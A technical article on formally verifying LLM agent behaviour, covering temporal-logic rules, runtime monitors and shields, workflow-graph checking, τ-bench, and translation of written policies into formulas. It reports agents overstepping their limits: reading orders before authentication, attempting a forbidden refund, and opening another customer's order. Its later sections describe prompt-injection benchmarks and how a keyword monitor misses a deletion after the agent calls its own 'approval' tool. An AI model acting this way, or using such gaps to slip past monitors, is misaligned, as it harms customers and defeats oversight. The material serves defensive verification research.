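# Formal verification of LLM agent behaviour: SMT-based temporal constraints, shielding and probabilistic model checking

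## What is being verified when an LLM agent is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish that a system satisfies a precisely stated rule. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, communication protocols and control software, and researchers have more recently applied it to LLM agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing calls to outside functions (a database lookup, a payment) and reading the results. Many of the important rules for these agents concern the order of calls. A bank's agent may send money only after someone has approved the transfer, and a shop's agent may open an order only after it has established who is asking. Checking such a rule requires looking at more than one call in isolation, because whether a call is allowed depends on what happened before it.

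### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a language model inside an ordinary program. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three parts: the model, which turns one string of text into another; a tool runner, which holds the functions and the data they act on; and a runtime, which carries text between the two in a loop.

1. The runtime sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns some text.
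2. The runtime looks in that text for a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and adds a record of the request to the prompt.
3. The tool runner executes the function. This is the only step that changes the data behind the tools, which for a shop means the order database.
4. The runtime appends the result to the prompt, and the loop starts again.

If the text contains no tool call, the runtime hands it to the user and the loop stops.

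The natural place for a check is between steps 2 and 3, when a call exists as structured data but has not yet had any effect. Monitors read the sequence of calls and report breaches. Shields block or replace a call before it runs. Neither proves anything about the neural network. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in its system model, where monitors read only the messages, the tool calls and the results, and the model's internal reasoning is "neither observed nor constrained". The proofs treat the model as a black box that might return any string.

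The guarantee is that whatever text the model produces, no call that reaches the tool runner breaks the rules. It therefore still holds if the model is replaced, receives a hostile prompt or makes mistakes, but only if the agent has no other route to the data. If the agent can also query the order database directly from a command line, a proof about the official lookup function is worth little. The guarantee also depends on the tools returning true results and the rules being the right ones.

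*LEANGUARD* (2026) is a guardrail whose policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It includes a proof that, for every possible history of calls, the policy evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the temporal rule. This proof covers the evaluator rather than the whole system, which also includes the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, calls static verification of such whole pipelines currently impractical and recommends checking them as they run.

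### A shop's service agent, and two traces

Take an agent that handles customer service for an online shop, under two rules:

- **Authentication rule:** it must authenticate the customer before it reads an order.
- **Refund rule:** it may send a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

Both come from the retail policy of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents on customer-service tasks.

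Checking the rules requires a record of what the agent did, called a trace. A trace is the sequence of the agent's tool calls, with their arguments, their results and any state that the checker read along the way. For each event, Kamath and colleagues store the tool, its input, the relevant state just before the call, and the output. Here is a trace that follows the rules, with simplified tool names. Mia paid for order W1 with card_1.

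```
1  authenticate(email = "mia@example.com")    -> customer: mia
2  read_order(order = "W1")                   -> owner: mia, paid with: card_1
3  refund(order = "W1", to = "card_1")        -> accepted
```

And a bad one:

```
1  read_order(order = "W1")                   -> owner: mia, paid with: card_1
2  authenticate(email = "mia@example.com")    -> customer: mia
3  refund(order = "W1", to = "paypal_1")      -> accepted
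```

The bad trace breaks both rules. Its first call is identical to the second call of the good trace, including the argument, and is a breach only because of its position. The refund call is in an acceptable position but has the wrong argument, which the checker can detect only by looking up how Mia paid.

Agents have made both mistakes in experiments. Kamath and colleagues ran a τ-bench case in which a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. The agent, supervised by DynaGuard (a guardrail that uses a second language model as judge), looked up the order and disclosed its details without first authenticating the customer. In another case, a customer insists on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it.

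The contents of the trace limit what can be verified. The τ-bench policy also requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes an order. That "yes" arrives as a chat message, so a trace of tool calls alone cannot show whether the customer gave it. But a trace can record much that the final outcome does not show. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of two agents that answer a question about a code base identically, one after searching the files and the other from memory without opening any, so a test of the answer cannot tell them apart.

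### Rules over sequences

The standard notation for rules like these is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Classical LTL describes sequences that never end, but agent runs do end, so most work on agents uses the finite-trace version, LTLf. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) defines this version and gives a way to build monitors for it.

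The starting point is a set of yes-or-no facts about each step. For the shop, let *auth* be true at a step where an authentication call succeeded, and *access* at a step where the agent reads an order. The operators then have these meanings at a given step of the trace:

- $\mathsf{X}\,p$ ("next"): there is a next step, and $p$ holds there. A weaker version also counts as true when the trace has no next step.
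- $\mathsf{F}\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\,p$ ("always"): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ ("until"): $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

A first attempt at "no access before authentication" would be $\neg\mathit{access}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{auth}$. This is slightly wrong. "Until" requires that *auth* really does happen, so a customer who asks about opening hours and leaves would put the agent in breach. The rule needs a second way to be true:

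$$(\neg\mathit{access}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{auth})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{access}$$

The agent either reads no order until it has authenticated someone, or never reads an order at all. The good trace satisfies the first condition at its first step. In the bad trace, *access* holds at step 1 with no *auth* before it, so both conditions fail, and no later action can change that. The refund rule is simpler and can be written as $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{refund} \to (\mathit{original} \lor \mathit{giftcard}))$, where *original* and *giftcard* describe the destination of the refund.

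Once Mia has authenticated, the authentication formula still permits the agent to read anyone's order, because *auth* and *access* don't specify who authenticated or whose order is read. Kamath and colleagues fix this by also requiring that the authenticated customer own the order. Expressing this requirement takes a logic with variables, which is more expressive than plain LTL.

Both shop rules are safety properties, which means they require that something bad never happens. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that violates the rule however it continues. For any safety property in LTL, there is a finite automaton that recognises exactly the bad prefixes. The monitors in *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) rely on this known result. The automaton for the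 authentication rule has three states. It starts in "waiting". A successful authentication moves it to "satisfied", a premature access moves it to "violated", and it stays in whichever of the two it reaches.

A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Suppose the shop also wants every refund to lead to a confirmation email, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{refund} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{email})$. No unfinished trace can refute this, since the email may still be on its way. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore let a monitor return one of four verdicts: permanently true, permanently false, true for now, and false for now. Applied to the shop:

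| Trace so far | No access before authentication | Every refund leads to an email |
|---|---|---|
| no calls yet | true for now | true for now |
| order read, nobody authenticated | permanently false | true for now |
| customer authenticated first | permanently true | true for now |
| then order read and refund made | permanently true | false for now |
| then email sent | permanently true | true for now |

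The email rule can't be judged true or false until the agent's run ends. A component that blocks calls can enforce the authentication rule by refusing one call, but it can't enforce the email rule this way, because refusing a call doesn't produce an email. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave "eventually" rules out of their online checks and evaluate them on the finished trace. Another option is to add a deadline. "An email within three steps of the refund" is a safety property, because three steps without an email after the refund are a bad prefix.

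### Solvers and Markov chains

Work on agents also often uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. Given "x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 5", it returns "satisfiable" and the solution x = 4. If the last condition is x < 4 instead, it returns "unsatisfiable". For an agent, the formula combines the rules, the trace so far and the call the model has just proposed. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the call must not run.

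A Markov chain models a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. For example, one might estimate from past runs that an agent facing an unknown customer authenticates the customer next in 98% of cases and reads an order in 2%. Probabilistic model checking uses these probabilities to compute how likely the system is to satisfy a temporal rule. The agent itself is not a Markov chain over so few states, because its next call depends on the whole prompt. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the chosen states summarise what came before.

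### Before, during and after

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) surveys 38 studies and sorts them by when checking takes place. Checking takes place before execution in fifteen studies, during it in eight and afterwards in six. The classification doesn't apply to the other nine, which are mostly surveys and descriptions of agent architectures.

Checking before deployment covers every path that the design allows, including those that no test exercises, but it requires a design to analyse. Checking during execution examines the agent's actual behaviour, one proposed call at a time, and can stop a breach before it takes effect, but it cannot take into account calls the agent has yet to make. Checking after execution uses the complete trace, so every rule has a definite answer. This is useful for audits and for comparing agents, but it is too late to prevent a breach such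 as a data leak. Kekatos and colleagues check after execution, replaying recorded benchmark runs through a monitor without running any agent.

### AgentProof: checking the workflow graph

Some agents do have a design to inspect. Developers often build them in frameworks such as LangGraph or CrewAI, where the program is a graph whose nodes are steps (a model call, a tool, a human approval) and whose edges are the permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts this graph from four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

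AgentProof makes two kinds of check. The first kind, structural checks, tests whether the workflow graph can reach its exits, whether any step leads nowhere, and whether there is a human approval step. In one test workflow, which sorts incoming email, the developer has added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgotten to connect it to the step that sends them. AgentProof reports the exact path on which such a message gets stuck.

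Temporal checks combine the graph with an automaton. The verifier explores pairs of graph nodes and automaton states, starting from the entry node and the initial state. When it follows an edge to a new node, it advances the automaton according to the tool at that node. If it reaches a pair whose automaton state is "violated", the path it took is a counterexample. If it explores every reachable pair without finding a violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, so the search takes little compute.

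For a shop workflow that goes from greeting to authentication to order lookup, the search with the three-state automaton above finds no violation. If a developer adds a shortcut from greeting straight to order lookup for returning customers, the search reaches "order lookup, violated" in one step.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that the agents could never reach because they brainstormed in an endless loop, and two had lesser faults. Ten had no human approval step, though the researchers say some of these were low-risk and arguably didn't need one. They also wrote 15 temporal policies and compared the graph search with ten random simulated runs per workflow. The search found all the violations that the simulations found and one more, a missing human review after an email draft, on a path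 that none of the random runs took. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes.

The defect counts are weak evidence about real software because the researchers wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. The counts show that the tool finds such mistakes but give no estimate of how common they are. The policy language is also narrower than the method. It has no operators for the past and does not allow a negated condition before "until", so a developer cannot directly write "no access before authentication" in it. Its version of "a deployment must eventually be followed by approval" counts as violated only when a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment passes even if nobody ever approves it.

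A more basic limit is that the graph records only which tool can follow which, not arguments or results. It therefore cannot show whether authentication succeeded or whether the agent followed the refund rule, which is about the value of one argument.

An agent that plans as it goes has no fixed workflow. The shop's service agent, in its usual form, is one model with a list of tools, and it chooses the next tool after reading the last result. Drawn as a graph, this is a model node with an edge to every tool and an edge back from each. Every order of calls is a path through that graph, including every forbidden order. A search would report that the agent might read an order before authenticating anyone, which is true but which the developer already knew. AgentProof's guarantee still holds, since it never passes a graph that contains a violating path, but it would reject every agent built this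 way. A milder form of the problem arises whenever the model decides a branch in a workflow, because the search counts both branches as possible even if one never occurs. Some frameworks also let an agent alter its own graph while running, after which the earlier check no longer applies. Dantas and colleagues regard planning on the fly as the dominant mode in realistic deployments, which is why most attempts to enforce rules on agents do so during execution.

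### τ-bench

Many of the experiments on enforcing rules during execution use τ-bench, which supplies tools, a written policy and a simulated customer for the agent being tested. It has 115 tasks for a retail agent and 50 for an airline agent. The retail part has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. A language model plays the customer from a script hidden from the agent ("you want to return the water bottle and exchange the pet bed…") and reveals the customer's requests in conversation. The agent gets the policy as a text document. The tools enforce some of its rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as the airline's rule that basic economy flights cannot be changed, hold only if the agent follows them.

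When the benchmark appeared in June 2024, GPT-4o, the best model at the time, solved 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. For GPT-4o in retail, this fell below 25% at eight attempts. These numbers don't describe current models, but another result from the same paper is still useful for interpreting later experiments. Removing the policy document from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's success rate by only 4 percentage points in retail but by 22 in the airline domain. Much of the retail policy is what a sensible assistant would do anyway, so the airline tasks are a better test of whether an agent follows rules it could not have guessed.

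The tasks are still in use, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports results for a GPT 5.4 agent on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain where, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the customer and the agent can call tools.

The scoring is the most important detail for work on verification. An episode succeeds if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. Because reading an order doesn't change the database, an agent that opens Mia's order before authenticating her and then refunds the right card ends with the same database as one that did everything in order, and gets full marks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example of an agent that issues a return without asking for the customer's confirmation. Studies of enforcement therefore report two further quantities: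 conformance, the share of runs whose traces satisfy the formal rules, and utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes both correctly and in conformance. The benchmark includes neither, and its policy is in English, so anyone who wants to measure conformance has to write the formal rules first.

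## Turning a written policy into temporal formulas

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, but monitors and solvers need formulas, so someone has to translate the policies. The guarantees of formal verification do not cover this translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that runtime enforcement cannot recover a condition that the formal policy leaves out.

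The rule "confirm the user's identity before any change", condensed from τ-bench's retail policy, doesn't specify which calls count as changes, whether one confirmation covers the whole conversation, whether the user must own the order, or how long the confirmation lasts. Different answers lead to different formulas, some of which need a more expressive logic than LTL.

### One sentence, five formulas

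The simplest reading needs only plain LTL and has the same form as the earlier rule about reading orders. Keep *auth* as before, and let *change* hold at a step where the agent changes an order. Write $p\ \mathsf{W}\ q$ ("weak until") as shorthand for $(p\ \mathsf{U}\ q) \lor \mathsf{G}\,p$. The rule is then

$$\neg\mathit{change}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{auth}$$

and one authentication covers every later change. A stricter shop might want a new authentication for each change:

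$$(\neg\mathit{change}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{auth})\ \land\ \mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{change} \to \mathsf{X}(\neg\mathit{change}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{auth})\big)$$

Here $\mathsf{X}$ is the weak "next". Both formulas are cheap to check, since a three-state automaton is enough for each. Both also accept the following trace, in which order W2 belongs to another customer, Noah:

```
1  authenticate(email = "mia@example.com")    -> customer: mia
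2  change_address(order = "W2", to = "...")   -> accepted
```

In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer named Sophia Hernandez gave her own email address and then asked to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order. An agent running Qwen3-14B under AgentSpec, a rule-based guardrail, authenticated Sophia correctly and then tried to open Ethan's order.

First-order temporal logic has the variables needed to connect the person who authenticated with the order that changes:

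$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall o\,\forall u\ \big(\mathit{change}(o) \land \mathit{owner}(o,u) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{auth}(u)\big)$$

The operator $\mathsf{O}$ ("once") means "now or at some earlier step". So whenever the agent changes an order, its owner must already have authenticated. The trace above fails at step 2 because Noah never authenticated.

One could stay in plain LTL by giving every customer and every order its own proposition. For τ-bench's database, that means 500 authentication propositions and 1,000 change propositions. An automaton for the combined rule would have to remember which of the 500 customers have authenticated, so it could need about $2^{500}$ states, whereas a first-order monitor keeps a list of their names. Elkoussy and Perez instead expand each quantifier over the values that occur in the trace. A rule with two variables, on a trace with 3 customers and 20 orders,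 becomes 60 plain formulas.

Checking a recorded trace against a first-order rule is therefore practical. However, no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order temporal logic, whether some trace satisfies it, although this is always decidable for LTL. Comparing two versions of a rule, discussed below, is a problem of this kind.

Metric first-order temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators. If an authentication expires after 15 minutes, the right-hand side of the rule becomes

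$$\mathsf{O}_{[0,\,15\,\mathrm{min}]}\,\mathit{auth}(u)$$

The monitor now needs trustworthy timestamps and has to store each customer's latest authentication time. Future deadlines are harder to monitor because the monitor can't give a verdict until the deadline passes. Agent policies do contain time limits. In one of Kamath and colleagues' adversarial airline tasks, a customer tries to cancel an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking it.

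A simpler way to express deadlines is to stay in plain LTL and track time outside the formula, as *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) does. In its mine rover example, a proposition becomes true when 60 seconds have run out, and the rule requires the rover to leave the blast zone before then. Each deadline needs its own proposition, and the guarantee depends on some component setting that proposition correctly.

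The four formulas disagree on quite short traces:

| Trace | Once per conversation | Once per change | Owner | Owner, within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia authenticates, her order changes at once | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Mia authenticates, Noah's order changes at once | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Mia authenticates, two of her orders change at once | pass | fail | pass | pass |
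| Mia authenticates, her order changes an hour later | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Nobody authenticates, nothing changes | pass | pass | pass | pass |

A fifth version of the rule has no column here, because no single trace can satisfy or violate it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes the states of a probabilistic model, such as a Markov chain, and puts bounds on probabilities:

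$$\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.01}\,[\,\neg\mathit{auth}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{change}\,]$$

The rule holds in a state if the probability of changing an order without prior authentication is at most 1%. Suppose an agent facing an unknown customer authenticates next with probability 0.90, asks another question with probability 0.08 and changes an order with probability 0.02. The probability $x$ of an eventual breach satisfies $x = 0.02 + 0.08x$, so $x \approx 0.022$ and the rule fails.

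For a larger model the checker solves one such equation per state, which is fast. But someone has to estimate the probabilities. Standard PCTL also has no variables, so the confusion between Mia and Noah recurs unless the states record who owns what. PCTL does let a developer state a tolerance, which suits an agent that nobody can fully control.

### Rules that pass because nothing happened

The last row of the table passes every rule because each rule is in effect an implication, and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it is the right result for a customer who only asks about opening hours.

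A rule that applies only after a trigger can be satisfied simply because the trigger was defined too narrowly and never occurs. The retail agent in τ-bench, for example, has separate tools for cancelling an order, returning it and changing its address. If the translator defines *change* as "the agent called a tool whose name begins with *modify*", a rule about changes doesn't cover cancellations. An agent could then cancel orders for unverified users and still score 100% conformance.

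A trace can satisfy an implication only because the trigger never occurred. To test for this, one can replace the second half of the implication with "false" and check the trace again. If the trace still passes, the authentication condition played no part in the verdict. Over a whole benchmark, a conformance rate is hard to interpret without the share of runs in which the trigger occurred, because an agent that never calls a tool gets a perfect rate.

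### How accurately language models translate

Early results concern planning languages. The Planetarium benchmark (2024) had models turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the usual input language of automated planners. Of GPT-4o's outputs, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 24.8% were semantically correct. Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck of the field, cite a range from this benchmark that ends at 34.2%. These figures describe older models, and PDDL is not a temporal logic, but models of that generation did no better at LTL. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt produced syntactically correct formulas 78.2% of the time, but a formula equivalent to the intended one for only 14.7% of the requirements. Most of its errors were propositions that did not match the supplied context or did not exist.

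Newer models do much better, though how much better depends on the formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random formulas, some deeply nested, and paired them with 5,900 English sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly without examples and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the English sentences. Human reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 points. They looked only at sentences that every model had got wrong, so they would have missed any faults that raised the scores.

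The most recent figures come from Schön and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (at low reasoning effort) in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91.0% of 678 instructions for a robot, and GPT-6 Astra 88.5%. Their scores were 97.2% and 96.2% on 599 commands for the mine rover, and 74.0% and 73.3% on nested formulas from Bayat and colleagues' data. A program checked every answer for logical equivalence with the reference.

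The higher of these numbers probably apply to a shop's policy, since policy rules tend to be shallow. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents through the operating system, includes a study of 607 written policies. Most were structurally simple, and 28% used a temporal condition such as "after" or "since". However, all of the LTL benchmarks above are propositional, so none of them tests whether a model would notice that Mia must own the order. A policy also has many rules. If a model gets each rule right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 30 rules right in a 30-rule policy is about 40%.

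Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt in 83% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 75%. Longer requirements were not reliably harder to translate. One of the two hardest requirements permits a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition is active, the override is permitted". That formula is vacuously true when a condition is active, so it does not forbid the override. The same mistake in the shop would turn "change an order only after authentication" into "after authentication, the agent may change an order".

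The other hard case involved permissions and roles, the main subject of agent policies. The rule was that only the person who started a call may talk, while others can only listen. The models often dropped one of the two roles, and 27% of their formulas were correct.

Work on agents often reports weaker measures than equivalence, such as whether a rule compiles or how much of the source text the rules cover. A rule can compile and cover its sentence but still have the implication backwards. A GPT-5.5 agent wrote rules that compiled for all 607 of the *ActPlane* policies in 34 minutes. To check their meaning, the researchers had two language-model agents review every rule and people review 100 of them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) have one model write access rules and another criticise them, and report that the result covers more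 of the source text than earlier hand-written rules.

### The specifications that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote

Kamath and colleagues tested automatic policy translation in Agent-C, their system that blocks any tool call that would break its specification. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the tool descriptions, a list of available database checks and one worked example, and asked it to write the rules. With these rules in force, an agent running Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the hand-written rules.

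The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kamath and colleagues do not state which specification they measured it against. If they used the machine-written rules, the blocking would have produced the same figure even with a poor translation. If they used the hand-written rules, the figure is informative, but only about customers with no forbidden goal. They also built 17 adversarial retail tasks, several of which involve other people's orders, but report no results on these tasks for the machine-written rules.

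They print one pair of rules side by side, for the tool that opens a customer's profile. The hand-written rule requires an earlier successful lookup, by email or by name and postcode, that returned the same customer ID as the profile's. The machine-written rule has a wildcard in place of the profile ID, so after Mia authenticates, it lets the agent open Noah's profile. The plain LTL formula has the same gap, even though this rule language has variables.

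The machine-written rule also contains six extra conditions joined by "or". Each is an implication requiring the agent to open the profile before using some other tool, such as the one for cancellations, so it is true in any conversation that doesn't involve that tool. The group can fail only if the agent uses all six tools in one conversation, so in practice it checks nothing. Kamath and colleagues call both rules correct and say the rules for other tools already cover the added checks.

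### Checking a translation

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translating from English by stating their constraints directly in terms of the tools' names and arguments. For their benchmark, they derive each task's constraints from a correct reference trace. Anyone who does translate can ask a policy's author what an ambiguous sentence means, but it is hard to know when to ask. A translator could sample several formulas and ask whenever they differ, but the formulas have to be compared by meaning rather than wording. In Newcomb and Ochoa's data, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent in its wording, partly because it wrote the same rule in different ways. The sampled formulas may also all be wrong. For the override requirement, four of the six models produced no correct formula in five attempts.

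Decomposition splits the translation into smaller steps. Newcomb and Ochoa describe nl2spec, a tool that shows the user which fragment of the sentence became which part of the formula, so the user can repair one fragment at a time. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) restricts the model to filling in a fixed template, which a compiler turns into the policy. Schön and colleagues replace text generation with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. Every answer yields a well-formed formula, but the method can produce only formulas that the questions anticipate. For the robot instructions, their questions covered 674 of the 678 reference formulas. Decomposition helps less with errors in how the parts fit together, such as a reversed implication, where every fragment is correct but the condition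 and the consequence are swapped.

Other checks work on the finished rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends confirming that each requirement has at least one formal rule, then searching the rules for contradictions, redundancy and surprising conditions under which they allow an action. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then a checking program in Lean, with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors, but not mistakes the model may have made when translating the English policy into the specification.

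An equivalence check compares two independent formalisations, $\varphi$ and $\psi$, of the same policy sentence. A solver searches for a trace that satisfies $\varphi \land \neg\psi$ or $\neg\varphi \land \psi$. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the policy's author can decide whether the policy should allow the trace, without reading any logic. For example, the trace might show the agent changing two orders after one authentication. For LTL, the search is automatic and complete. For first-order rules it generally isn't, so a practical tool would have to restrict the search, for example to traces with three customers. Equivalent formulas can still be wrong, because two translators can misread a sentence in the same way.

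The same caution applies to back-translation. To filter their training data, Schön and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 paraphrase sentences and then, in a separate call, turn each paraphrase back into a formula. The result was equivalent to the original for 7,488 of 7,780 paraphrases, but the same model did both steps and may have made the same misreading in each. Bayat and colleagues instead turn the formula into English with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm the result. This is more reliable, but the user can only catch errors that show up in the English. The first formula in this section comes back as roughly "no order changes until authentication happens", and most shop managers would accept that as their policy. The formula also allows the trace in which Mia authenticates and Noah's order changes, which they would be less likely to accept.

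## Monitoring traces against first-order temporal rules

A three-state monitor was enough for the authentication rule in plain LTL. The version that links each order to its owner needs a monitor that can store names.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

An adapter first turns each tool call into a typed event that keeps only the facts the rules mention. When the shop's authentication tool returns the customer Mia, the event is *auth(mia)*. A change to order W2 becomes *change(W2)*, and the adapter adds *owner(W2, noah)* from the order database. A product search produces no event, because no rule mentions it.

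The monitor then updates its summary of the past. The rule that an order's owner must authenticate before the agent changes the order looks back over the whole trace, but the monitor doesn't need to keep the whole trace. It keeps only the set $A$ of customers who have authenticated so far. At step $i$ the update is

$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cup \{u : \mathit{auth}(u)\ \text{holds at step } i\}$$

The monitor looks for counterexamples, which are pairs $(o,u)$ where the agent changes order $o$ at step $i$, customer $u$ owns $o$, and $u$ is not in $A_i$.

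| Event | Stored set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *auth(mia)* | {mia} | no violation |
| *change(W1)*, *owner(W1, mia)* | {mia} | no violation |
| *change(W2)*, *owner(W2, noah)* | {mia} | violation: W2, noah |

MonPoly, the monitor used in most of the work below, checks traces against rules written in a large part of metric first-order temporal logic. It takes the negation of the rule, evaluates it from the smallest subformulas upwards, and stores each intermediate result in a finite table that it updates at the next event (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*). Because the tables have to be finite, the use of "not" is restricted. Infinitely many values satisfy "has not authenticated", for example, so MonPoly accepts this condition only where another part of the formula supplies a finite list of candidates, such as the owners of the orders being changed.

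MonPoly can also add and count. One of its example rules limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. At the second withdrawal, MonPoly outputs her name and the $12,000 total.

A monitor's storage needs depend on the rule. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), operators such as "once" need constant storage in a logic without variables, while their timed versions need variable-size sets of time intervals. When rules have variables, the monitor's tables also grow with the number of different values. In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the trace, which hardly matters for a conversation of a few dozen calls. MonPoly has checked logs of 26 billion events at Google, after researchers split them into slices.

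A monitor can have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues present a monitor with a machine-checked proof that it reports exactly the violations the logic defines. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the formula and the log. On one test formula, the verified monitor processed about 4,000 events per second and MonPoly 23,000, both far more than the number of calls an agent makes per second. Tests on random inputs found corner cases in which MonPoly and DejaVu, another first-order monitor, deviated from the standard semantics.

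The adapter is harder to get right than the monitor because it determines what information the monitor receives. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states that a monitor can always give the right answer if and only if any two histories the adapter maps to the same trace require the same answer. If the adapter drops the task identifier from approvals, the monitor can't distinguish an approval for one task from an approval for another. Dropping even irrelevant events can cause wrong answers. For example, if a rule requires an approval within the last six events, removing diagnostic events can make an older approval appear to fall within that window.

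### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested this method on published recordings from agent-security benchmarks. The largest set comes from AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile instructions in an email or other content can divert an agent from its user's task. It covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and labels each run by whether the attack succeeded. The detailed results use runs of GPT-4o from May 2024, of which 6,680 were under attack and 123 were benign. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680. STAC, the other main source, has 483 attack chains, each a series of harmless-looking tool calls followed by a harmful one.

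The researchers wrote five rules, all of the same form:

$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall a\ \big(\mathit{risky}(a) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big)$$

The risky actions are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. The adapter identifies both risky actions and approvals by keywords in the tool names.

In STAC chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then performs a deletion. The two read-only calls produce no events, so MonPoly receives an approval followed by a destructive action and reports no violation. In chain 0, it receives an export without approval and reports a violation.

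The example also shows a weakness of the mapping. Every STAC chain is an attack, so MonPoly missed one when it reported no violation on chain 395. The agent itself made the "approval" call, and the call's name alone doesn't show that any person agreed to the deletion.

| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all four areas | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| – banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
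| – Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| – office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| – travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | no benign runs |

The AgentDojo attack column counts only successful attacks. The rules raised alarms on 36 of 123 benign runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%), so a successful attack was about 2.4 times as likely to raise an alarm as a benign task. In banking the ratio was only about 1.2, because attackers and customers both want to move money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules could help select runs for human review but could not serve as a gate.

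The rules also performed poorly on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases consist of harmful text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, which can't be detected from the order or type of the calls.

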